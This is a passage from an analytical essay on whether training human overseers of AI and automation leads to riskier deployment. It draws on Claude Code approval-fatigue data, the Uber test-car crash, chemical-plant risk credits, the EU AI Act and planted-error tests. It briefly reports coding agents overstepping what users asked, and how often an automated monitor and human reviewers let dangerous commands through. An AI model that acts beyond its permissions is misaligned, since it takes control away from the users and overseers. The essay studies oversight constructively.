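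Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The Decoder reports that users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and because they already had enough help to carry on alone in 7 per cent.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as good news and the rise among users in general as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, since people need to correct an agent less as it improves but watch it more when they give it more freedom. The number of interventions is therefore weak evidence about the quality of oversight unless we also know how many were needed.

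People who know a system well don't always become more tolerant of its risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many staff at the two companies doubt that their strongest models can be released safely.

### What the figures cannot separate

The study measured users' experience rather than their training. By their 750th session, users have had a lot of practice, some luck and perhaps a course at work, any of which could have changed how they use the agent. Confidence can grow without further lessons, as it did for the drivers in Maryland.

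The users who stay may also differ from those who leave. For example, a group of 1,000 new users might include 200 who always approve automatically and 800 who never do. If all of the 200 but only 300 of the 800 keep using the agent, the share who approve automatically rises from 20 to 40 per cent without anyone changing their behaviour. The data on experience include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged more than four a day. Such people are probably unusual in other ways too.

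They also reached their 750th session late in the period, when the models were better. Anthropic could separate the effect of better models from that of bolder users by comparing people who were equally new in October and in January. If the January newcomers used automatic approval more than the October newcomers did, experience can't be the whole explanation.

Anthropic has some evidence that better models weren't the only cause. Between October and January, the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumping whenever a new model came out. But better models could also produce a smooth rise if users take weeks to discover what each one can do. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so new users may have lowered the figure even if no existing user became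 more cautious.

Finally, users' settings do not always reflect their preferences. Step-by-step approval was the default, so some new users who would have liked automatic approval from the start may not have found it yet.

These records do not show that the extra autonomy was harmful. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible on the service through which other companies use its models. It also argues that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, some of the early caution was under-reliance, and users were right to drop it. But the estimate came from Claude itself, and Anthropic sells the agent, so independent figures on harm would be more convincing.

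### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users accept 93 per cent of permission requests, and uses the term *approval fatigue* for the habit of clicking through them unread. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes the same problem at Cursor, another maker of coding agents.

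A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, so they don't approve everything, though a plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does.

Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers to find out whether people were reading the requests. Partway through a coding session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

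That decline looks like fatigue rather than risk compensation, because the testers became less careful while their protection stayed the same. The decline may exaggerate how careless programmers are at work, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. The testers with the longest sessions may also have differed from the rest. Even the early figure is very low for a command that was meant to be obvious.

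Users who tired of the permission requests could avoid them by either confining the agent to a sandbox, which takes effort to set up and blocks some useful work, or switching the checks off. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026, 62 per cent of users had either bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do nearly anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

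Anthropic therefore built "auto mode", in which a second AI check reviews the riskier actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. It blocked 89 per cent of the commands that the testers saw. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, auto mode missed 17 per cent. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

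Auto mode is a safety measure that people could respond to by taking more risk. Anthropic advertises that it makes long unattended runs more practical, and says that business customers who adopted it complete about 25 per cent more packages of code changes. In the test, 86 per cent of dangerous commands got past the human reviewers and 11 per cent got past auto mode. If the number of dangerous commands also rose by 25 per cent, the number getting past auto mode would equal about 14 per cent of the original total, which would cancel only about 4 per cent of the safety gain. The agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel the whole gain. A team whose reviewers already caught 90 per cent of dangerous commands would have no such gain, because auto mode caught only 89 per cent.

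Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another default. A researcher who looks only at how much the agent does without asking will see a jump that month, most of which could come from people who never opened the settings.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

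*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), shows that the vehicle's operator had extensive formal training. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks, in the classroom, on a closed track and on public roads. Trainees learned what the system couldn't do and practised with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. They had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They also had to pass a written test and a driving test, and satisfy a mentor.

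The operator passed, and by the time of the crash she had completed the same test route 73 times with the car driving itself. She had also received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. These criteria don't directly measure whether someone watches the road.

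The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash. It blamed the operator's distraction, which it called a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system poorly because it seldom fails. The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A person can therefore know a system's limits, pass every test and still stop watching. The crash doesn't show that training caused the complacency, because an untrained operator might have looked away just as much.

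When this operator joined in mid-2017, every test car carried two people. One watched the road, ready to take over, and the other followed the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber switched to one person per car. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one operator to handle both jobs.

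Uber attributed this decision to the number of cars and the tablet, and the investigation does not show that trust in trained operators drove it. According to TechYes (2019), the operator had the impression that the decision was more a matter of policy and that it coincided with a change of chief executive. The NTSB described no improvement in training just before the change, whereas the tablet was new. Uber must have had some confidence in its operators to leave them alone in the cars, but it had already trained them when they worked in pairs. To attribute the decision to the training, we would need evidence that Uber would have kept two people in each car if the course had been worse.

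The tablet fits the theory of risk compensation better. It made the work easier, and Uber used the gain to put more cars on the road instead of keeping a second operator in each one. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. The second person could have spotted the pedestrian and would also have reminded the driver, by being there, to pay attention.

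Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar and the radar in Uber's own system might interfere with each other. Uber's software suppressed hard braking for a second after detecting a danger, partly so that the operator could take over. The design therefore depended heavily on one operator paying attention, and managers rarely checked whether the operator was doing so, even though a camera was filming.

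After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car, fitted a camera system that sounded an alarm when the driver looked away, and turned the factory-installed automatic braking back on. It also expanded its training and cut the top test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. The deployment became much less risky as training increased, but we can't credit the training for that, because the changes followed a death and a public investigation.

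### What an organisation would need to log

Uber had the video it needed to measure how closely its operators watched the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, but supervisors usually looked at the video only after someone had reported a possible violation. They recorded only the checks that found a violation, so Uber couldn't have calculated how common phone use was or whether it increased when operators began to work alone. Reviewing a small random sample of video every week would have shown both.

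More data doesn't solve the problem if it doesn't follow the same people over time. A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. To detect risk compensation, an organisation would have to follow each overseer from before the course until well after it and record enough to test the other explanations for any change.

| What to record | What it helps to test |
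|---|---|
| Date and content of each course, with test scores | Whether the change followed training or just experience |
| Who changed each permission, when, and what the default was | Whether people chose the setting |
| Version of the AI in use | Whether the system had improved |
| Who stopped using or overseeing the system | Whether the cautious people had left |
| Number of requests since the last break | Whether overseers were tired |
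| Share of planted errors that overseers caught | Whether they had become more skilled |
| Amount of work, its stakes and any harm | Whether the extra risk cancelled the gain |

Planted errors would require the most resources. If overseers caught 20 per cent of them before the course and 30 per cent after it, an organisation would need roughly 300 planted errors in each period to detect the difference reliably. A team of 100 could reach that number with three per person in each period, but a small clinic would have to pool its results with others.

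If everyone takes the course in the week a new model arrives, researchers can't use the logs to separate the course's effect from the model's. An organisation that plans to train all its staff could instead choose at random who takes the course first, as the English PrEP trial did with its drug. If the trained staff grant more permissions than those still waiting, in the same month and with the same model and defaults, the course is the likely reason.

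That comparison works for programmers who set their own permissions, but not for a decision like Uber's, which affected every operator. For decisions of that kind, managers would have to record at the time which check they were removing, why they thought that was safe, and whether they would have removed it if the staff had not been trained.

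## How rules and certificates count trained overseers

A training course can lead an organisation to accept more risk even if the people who took it feel no bolder. Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft 1,000 reports a month and has a rule that no more than 20 serious errors may get through. If its radiologists catch 60 per cent of these errors, the AI can make 50. After the course, the risk office raises the catch rate it assumes to 80 per cent. The AI can now make 100 errors under the same rule, so the hospital can switch to a cheaper tool that is wrong twice as often.

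*Credit for training* is the reduction in estimated risk that an organisation records because the people in charge are trained. Suppose a hospital assumes that training has raised the share of errors its radiologists catch from 60 to 80 per cent, and so switches to a cheaper tool that makes 100 errors a month. If the radiologists do catch 80 per cent, patients are only as safe as before, because the cheaper tool's extra errors cancel the gain from training. If they still catch only 60 per cent, 40 errors a month get through, while the risk office's spreadsheet shows 20.

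### Operators in chemical plants

Chemical plants and fuel depots routinely do this kind of calculation, using a method called layers of protection analysis. An engineer estimates how often something will go wrong, such as a gauge sticking while a ship pumps petrol into a tank. The engineer then multiplies that by the chance that each safeguard, or layer, fails. The result has to be below a target the company sets.

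An operator who responds to an alarm can count as one of the layers. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, says that engineers typically assume the operator will fail one time in ten. They can claim one in a hundred at best, and only if the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* calls each tenfold reduction a "credit", as some engineers do.

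Suppose the gauge sticks once every ten years and the company wants at most one overfilled tank in 100,000 years. The table shows how reliable the other safeguards must then be, and what happens if the operator actually fails half the time.

| Assumed failure rate of the operator | Other safeguards may fail | Overfills per 100,000 years if the operator fails half the time |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 1 time in 10,000 | 0.5 |
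| 1 in 10 | 1 time in 1,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 time in 100 | 50 |

A company that counts a trained operator in its risk calculation can make its other safeguards ten times weaker, or a hundred times weaker if it claims the best figure for the operator. This resembles Wilde's thermostat, except that the company has written down its target level of risk.

A company can instead keep its strong safeguards, train its operators as well, and end up far below the target. After a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed and exploded in 2005, the HSE collected 15 of these analyses from fuel storage sites. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them closely. Most came from consultants, who had generally advised their clients to install highly reliable systems to prevent overfilling.

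The calculations were poor. Chambers and colleagues found some unsuitable or very uncertain data in most of the studies. Human error dominated many of the estimates, but only one study tested how much its result would change if an assumption was wrong, and it varied only one number.

Some analysts had also split a single human mistake into several steps and multiplied the chances together. If three steps each go wrong one time in ten, the chance that all three go wrong is one in 1,000, but only if the steps are independent. If an operator who gets the first step wrong, perhaps from tiredness, also gets each of the others wrong half the time, the chance is one in 40.

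The operator who responds to a problem may also have caused it. Someone who has misread a gauge for an hour, for example, may not believe the alarm. The HSE (2016) pointed out in a talk that operators both run the process and respond when it goes wrong, which makes it hard to show that they are an independent safeguard.

Engineers therefore attach conditions to the credit. According to guidance that the HSE cites for safety alarms, the operator needs a simple written response to each alarm and training in it, and the company should state and verify the operator's workload and performance. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) adds that every layer has to be kept in practice and regularly audited. It also says that human error rates are hard to measure on site, which is one reason some companies give operators no credit. Under the HSE's *Operator Response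 within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that a company credits with cutting risk more than tenfold counts as a safety system that includes the operator.

An AI overseer's task is usually harder than answering an alarm, because the overseer has to notice that something is wrong, while a plant operator hears the alarm and has a written response to follow. In Anthropic's test, 86 per cent of the testers let a plainly dangerous command through. They weren't trained overseers, but a company that assumed such reviewers would fail 10 per cent of the time would underestimate the harm nearly ninefold.

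### Drivers and pilots as safeguards

Carmakers also count on people to cope when a system fails. Under the international standard ISO 26262, engineers rate each dangerous fault in a car's electronics by how badly it could hurt someone, how often drivers are in a situation where it matters, and how easily people could avoid the harm, which is called *controllability*. A fault gets the best controllability rating if at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid harm, the middle one if at least 90 per cent could, and the worst if fewer could.

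The three ratings together determine how rigorously the carmaker has to develop the part, from level A to level D, the strictest. A fault that could kill someone in everyday driving requires level D if drivers would struggle to control it, level C if at least 90 per cent could control it, and level B if at least 99 per cent could. A higher estimate of how many drivers could cope therefore allows less rigorous development.

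The standard assumes that the driver has a licence, is fit to drive and obeys the law. It therefore gives credit for ordinary driver training, but training can't guarantee that a driver will obey the law. The operator of the Uber test car had passed her training but was looking at her phone.

A rating can rest on little evidence. If 20 test drivers all cope with a fault, this counts under the standard as support for the middle rating. But 20 successes show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that at least about 85 per cent of drivers could cope, and the rating requires 90 per cent. In the Maryland experiment, 58 of 73 drivers took the wheel within four seconds when the system handed back control. If drivers had needed to respond that fast to avoid a crash, the fault would have received the worst rating.

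Such an assumption proved fatal in aviation. Boeing's 737 MAX had a new subsystem that could push the nose down, and it contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots.

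In its safety assessment, Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it with a procedure they already knew. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with all the alarms the fault would set off in a real cockpit. Boeing expected too much of the training pilots already had. The pilots had not received better training or become overconfident.

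Kroll and colleagues criticise this kind of analysis more broadly. Engineers multiply small probabilities, often supplied by the manufacturer, and the tiny result gives everyone a false sense of control. The figures also tend to assume proper maintenance, which organisations undervalue. For an overseer, maintenance would include practice, rest and a manageable workload, none of which appears on a certificate.

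### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes training part of the decision about whether a system is safe enough to sell, though it contains no such arithmetic. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, from *deployers*, who use it at work. In the hospital example, the tool's maker is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, public benefits and regulated products.

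The Act was amended in July 2026, and its current provisions on trained overseers are as follows.

| Article | Who has to act | What they have to do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Support the development of AI literacy among staff | February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
| 9 | Providers of high-risk AI | Reduce risks until the remainder is acceptable | December 2027 or August 2028 |
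| 14 | Providers of high-risk AI | Build the system so that people can oversee it effectively | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI | Give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the later dates. The first is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and the second is for AI built into regulated products, which probably includes the hospital's tool. Most of the rules about overseers are therefore not yet in force, so nobody can say what effect they will have. Researchers have about a year to record how organisations make these decisions before the first rules apply.

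The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to reduce risks until the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safety measures, is "judged to be acceptable". The provider must first remove or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible, then control the risks it can't eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The German engineering association VDE reads this as making training a last resort.

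On that reading, a provider can't use overseers' training as a reason to skip a feasible improvement to the AI. This is stricter than the method used in chemical plants, where a trained operator can replace some hardware. But training can still make a deployment legal when better design can't remove a risk. This happens if the tool would be too dangerous with untrained overseers but its provider reasonably judges the risk acceptable with trained ones.

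Article 9 also requires providers to consider the training "to be expected by the deployer". It doesn't specify how much credit to give it, or what to do if the deployer's staff know less than expected. Providers must test the AI against thresholds set in advance, but Article 9 doesn't require a threshold for how many of the AI's errors overseers must catch.

Article 14 requires the system to let overseers understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Oversight must also match the system's risks and level of autonomy. A company could read that requirement in reverse and conclude that better oversight entitles it to give the system more autonomy.

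For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two trained people to confirm a match separately. If each person misses 20 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they would miss 4 per cent. If the second person misses half of the false matches that the first missed, the figure is 10 per cent. Two people who took the same course and see the same convincing photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes.

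Article 26 covers the people who do the overseeing. As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the article lists competence and training separately, so a record of training alone shouldn't be enough. It also requires deployers to monitor the system and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. It does not prescribe a test of competence and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

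The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened the rule that already applies. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. It now requires them only to support its development, and they need not guarantee any individual's level. The stated reasons are that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones.

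Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that organisations don't need certificates or standardised courses. It recommends that they record the type, content and length of their training and who took part, because a lack of AI literacy could count against them if someone is harmed. It also advises them to evaluate whether the training met its goals. But an employer that mainly wants legal protection may keep the attendance list and skip the evaluation.

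The World Economic Forum article adds that Articles 4 and 14 largely assume a stable relationship between human and machine abilities. If the AI improves while its overseers lose practice, their training records stay the same but become a less accurate guide to whether they can oversee it. In a chemical plant, an auditor is supposed to catch this kind of gap between training records and actual ability.

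### Does requiring oversight make bad systems respectable?

Ben Green objects to more than the quality of the training. In a 2022 paper on human oversight of government algorithms, Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require, so the policies legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. Agencies can adopt a system they would otherwise struggle to defend, and when it goes wrong, they and the vendor can blame the human overseer.

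In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) likewise warns that policymakers may mistake a human's presence for human judgement. In Spatola's research, people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then had trouble spotting even obvious errors. Spatola still wants governments to invest in training, provided it covers how people make decisions and not just how to use the tool.

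If an agency would use an algorithm anyway, a trained overseer who catches some errors is better than no overseer, which is the obvious reply to Green. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm for benefit claims would wrongly reject 100 people a year if nobody checked it, that reviewers catch 30 of those errors, and that the old manual process wrongly rejects 50 people a year. If the agency was going to use the algorithm regardless, the reviewers spare 30 people a year. But if it adopts the algorithm only because having reviewers makes it look safe, 70 people are wrongly rejected each year, 20 more than under the old process.

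On these numbers, a rule requiring reviewers reduces the expected number of errors only if there was more than a 40 per cent chance that the agency would have gone ahead without them. If trained reviewers catch 45 errors, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. If they catch more than half of the errors, the rule helps whether or not the agency would have gone ahead without them. This assumes that the agency doesn't respond to the training by using the algorithm for more claims.

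Green has good evidence that people are often poor overseers. The rest of the argument, that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems, is harder to establish from the policies themselves. To test it, researchers would need to compare the systems bought by agencies that have such a rule with those bought by similar agencies that don't.

Overseers can also help in a way the sum leaves out. If their manager wants to hear about problems, they can report a mistake they see every week, and the agency can then fix or withdraw the algorithm. Without overseers, the agency might learn about the mistake only from the people it had wrongly rejected.

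### Safety cases and the Nimrod crash

In some industries, a company must write a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. The company can easily include trained overseers in this argument by stating that a qualified person reviews every output and attaching the training records. It can then treat the hazard as addressed.

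The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them look for ways it could be unsafe. With a team of AI overseers, someone trying to show safety might list the courses the team had completed, while someone looking for problems might count the errors it had missed.

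The best-known example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case, finished the year before the fire, had missed the danger of fuel touching a very hot pipe. Those responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for some 30 years. When the manufacturer handed over its work, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified".

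A hospital whose AI has run for a year without a known disaster may make the same assumption and treat its safety case as a formality. A training record would then help fill out the document. The Nimrod is only one aircraft, though, and its safety case was a missed opportunity to find a danger that had already existed for decades. Haddon-Cave's review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer and renaming them "risk cases", which might remind the people writing them to look for risks.

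A good safety case is harder to write for AI. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Safety Paradox*, quote the UK AI Security Institute's view in 2023 that full safety cases were not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of the time. They also found that pressure to deploy new technology quickly can push aside safety checks. When time is short, a training course is attractive because an organisation can finish it by a fixed date, whereas nobody can promise to understand a new model by a deadline.

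### What a certificate can prove

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an independent audit. The labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, people thought labels could ease their worries about privacy but were less sure that a label could settle whether the AI performed well.

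The stronger effect for high stakes is concerning, because using AI where more can go wrong is one form of riskier deployment. But the participants were members of the public thinking about imagined uses, and the label described the AI rather than its overseers. Trusting an audited system more may also be sensible. To learn whether a certificate for overseers has the same effect on managers, researchers could give managers identical proposals for using an AI, with and without a note that the overseers were certified, and see which they approved.

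Much would depend on what the certificate is for.

| What the certificate attests | Example | What a manager can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | A list of people who took an AI literacy course | They were there |
| Knowledge | A written test on the AI's limits | They knew the answers that day |
| Measured performance | The share of planted errors caught during normal work | Roughly how many errors they miss, until the AI or the work changes |

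Only measured performance provides the number that a risk calculation needs. Knowledge is a poor substitute. Nearly all the drivers in Maryland knew what their job was, whichever training they'd had, but some were much more willing than others to take risks. Even a practical test can overstate how well people perform, because they usually try harder when they know someone is watching.

Measuring performance well takes more tests than most organisations would expect. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an overseer misses no more than one error in ten, the overseer has to catch 29 planted errors in a row. If the overseer misses one, the test needs 46 planted errors. To support the best figure in the chemical industry, one failure in a hundred, the overseer would have to catch 299 in a row. A hospital could reach that number by pooling the tests of all its radiologists, but a manager couldn't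 use the pooled result to decide whether a particular radiologist should work alone.

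## Oversight designs that could avoid the effect

An organisation worried about riskier deployments could keep training its overseers but change what the course teaches, what the certificate measures, or who decides how much the AI may do. No study has measured whether any of these changes keeps deployment decisions from becoming riskier. The grades in the table therefore refer only to whether each design does its immediate job, such as making people check more carefully.

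| Design | Route to greater risk that it blocks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on failures | Overseers' confidence outgrows their skill | Tested elsewhere, in simulated process control |
| Certificates based on planted errors | Managers trust a certificate that doesn't measure skill | Tested with AI overseers as a measure, but not as a certificate |
| No credit for training | A risk calculation lets training replace other safeguards | Only argued for |
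| Separate watchers and deciders | Overseers who feel safer loosen their own checks | Tested elsewhere, in pollution audits |
| Limits set in advance | The organisation expands as soon as it feels ready | Tested elsewhere, with young drivers |
| Pay and liability | Overseers gain by checking less | Tested elsewhere, in ordinary work |

### Training on failures

A course can show people the AI's failures and their own before they oversee real work. In the hospital example, radiologists would check old drafts with known errors, write down how many they think they caught, then see how many they missed. This exercise applies the idea behind Gregersen's insight training to AI, and it should keep people from becoming overconfident in their skill.

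Feedback probably matters a great deal. Zell and Krizan analysed 22 meta-analyses of how well people judge their own abilities. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Driving in Rain, Sleet, or Snow?*, they found that people judge themselves far more accurately when they get accurate feedback, and less accurately when the task is complex. Overseers do complex work and seldom hear about the errors they missed.

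Experiments with simulated industrial plants have tested the effect of exposing operators to a machine's failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later looked up more of the information they needed to verify the aid's advice, though still not all of it. The experiment was too small to show whether they also accepted fewer wrong diagnoses.

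The kind of failure people see in training also matters. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people for three and a half hours, each with an aid that was always right, sometimes misdiagnosed faults, or sometimes missed them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. A radiologist who has practised only on bleeds that the AI missed may likewise be poorly prepared for one that it falsely reports. The differences in trust created by the training also disappeared during the test, so one course may not keep people wary for long.

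An instructor can easily spoil such a course by choosing errors that everyone catches, because the trainees then finish with perfect scores and more confidence than before. Errors that are too hard may lead people to reject good advice, as the Estonian pupils did. The hospital also needs a supply of realistic failures, and new ones whenever the AI changes.

### Certificates based on planted errors

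Airports routinely test baggage screeners with planted threats. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This gives the airport a record of how each screener performs during normal work, and screeners the feedback that AI overseers lack.

A certificate for overseers could rest on the same kind of record. It could expire after six months, or as soon as the AI changes, so that managers don't rely on skill that has faded. Researchers have already used planted errors to measure how many dangerous commands got past Anthropic's testers and how far bad advice misled the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. But nobody has tested what managers do with a certificate based on such a measure.

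Planting errors can also change the performance it is meant to measure. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. A test day on which half the drafts contain an error will therefore make overseers look better than they are. It's better to scatter a few planted errors through ordinary work.

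Even a few planted errors may keep people more alert. Suppose the hospital's AI improves until only one report in 1,000 has a serious error. If the hospital plants errors in 20 more of every 1,000 reports, a radiologist meets errors about 20 times as often as before. Planting errors is then a safeguard in itself, and the catch rate could drop if the hospital stopped once everyone had a certificate.

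Most of the difficulty in testing overseers with planted errors is practical. Someone has to invent believable errors, because overseers who learn to recognise the fake ones will score well and still miss real ones. The software must also remove each planted error from a medical report before it reaches a patient. For an AI agent, a planted command has to look dangerous but do nothing.

### What 18 out of 20 proves

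Suppose a radiologist catches 18 of 20 planted errors. Their estimated catch rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 68 to 99 per cent. If they check all 1,000 of the hospital's monthly reports, 50 of which contain a serious error, they would miss an average of five errors at a catch rate of 90 per cent, 16 at 68 per cent, and less than one at 99 per cent.

The hospital might set 18 as the pass mark. The table shows how often radiologists of different ability would pass.

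| True catch rate | Chance of catching at least 18 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 92% |

About a third of radiologists whose true catch rate is 90 per cent of errors would fail, while a fifth of those who catch 80 per cent would pass. If the hospital allows three attempts and counts only the best, about half of the second group would pass, so the hospital will certify many people who aren't as good as their certificates suggest.

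If the radiologist catches 180 of 200 planted errors, the estimated range for their catch rate narrows to between 85 and 94 per cent. Planting 200 errors at 20 a month would take ten months, and the radiologist's skill could change in that time. The calculation also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the estimate will be too high however many are planted.

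### No credit for training

An organisation could train its overseers but ignore the training when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The hospital with a limit of 20 serious errors a month would keep assuming that its radiologists catch the same share of errors as before the course, so it couldn't switch to the cheaper, less accurate AI. If the radiologists really have improved, patients would get the full benefit.

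European rules on medical devices once did something similar. ISO 14971, the international standard on the risks of medical devices, ranks safe design as the best way to control a risk, followed by protective measures such as alarms, then safety information for users. Under an annex added to the European edition in 2012, manufacturers were not to count the information they gave users as reducing risk any further. The reason was that European law required manufacturers to inform users of residual risks, which implied that informing them did not reduce those risks.

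The European version of the standard's 2019 edition no longer contains the ban. Both that edition and the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 list safety information and, where appropriate, training for users as the last kind of measure. The ban is also a limited precedent because the annex dealt with information for users, not training courses. It came from a reading of the law rather than data on patients, so it is a precedent for such a rule, but not evidence that the rule makes anyone safer.

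If the alternative to the AI is a long wait for a human reading, a strict rule against counting a real improvement could harm patients by keeping a useful tool from them. Managers may also see little reason to pay for a course that doesn't help them meet any target.

A compromise is to credit overseers with only the low end of the margin of error around their test results. A radiologist who caught 18 of 20 planted errors would get credit for catching 68 per cent instead of 90. Under the limit of 20 uncaught errors a month, the AI could then make about 63 errors instead of 200. More testing would narrow the margin and earn more credit, so the hospital would have a reason to measure its overseers properly.

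### Separating those who watch from those who decide

An organisation can let overseers restrict or stop the AI but not widen its use. This removes their control over widening it, and control is one of Hedlund's conditions. Overseers can still read faster and less carefully, so this design doesn't protect the quality of each check.

It also fails if the person who decides has something to gain. Uber's managers, not its operators, decided that operators would work alone, which let the company run more cars.

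An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that independence can make auditors much more truthful. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. The changes were made together, and in the second year auditors were also paid for accuracy, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of independence. The results also may not carry over to overseeing AI, which is a different job from auditing a factory.

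Utah's prescribing pilots only partly separate these roles. The company runs the AI and the state decides whether the pilot may continue. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process*, outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience examine each proposal, and the state can test the product by trying to make it fail. But ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Zaid Fadul, the chief medical adviser of Nolla Health, is also on the physician team overseeing Nolla's pilot. The arrangement therefore depends on Fadul being a strict reviewer, which he may be.

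In an earlier pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The first results came from the company's own physicians, but Utah has begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board's role is only advisory, and the state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state may well have been right, since the review took place before any prescription went out. But an organisation that separates the roles still has to decide who may stop the AI, and it would be cautious to give more people the power to stop it than the power to expand its use.

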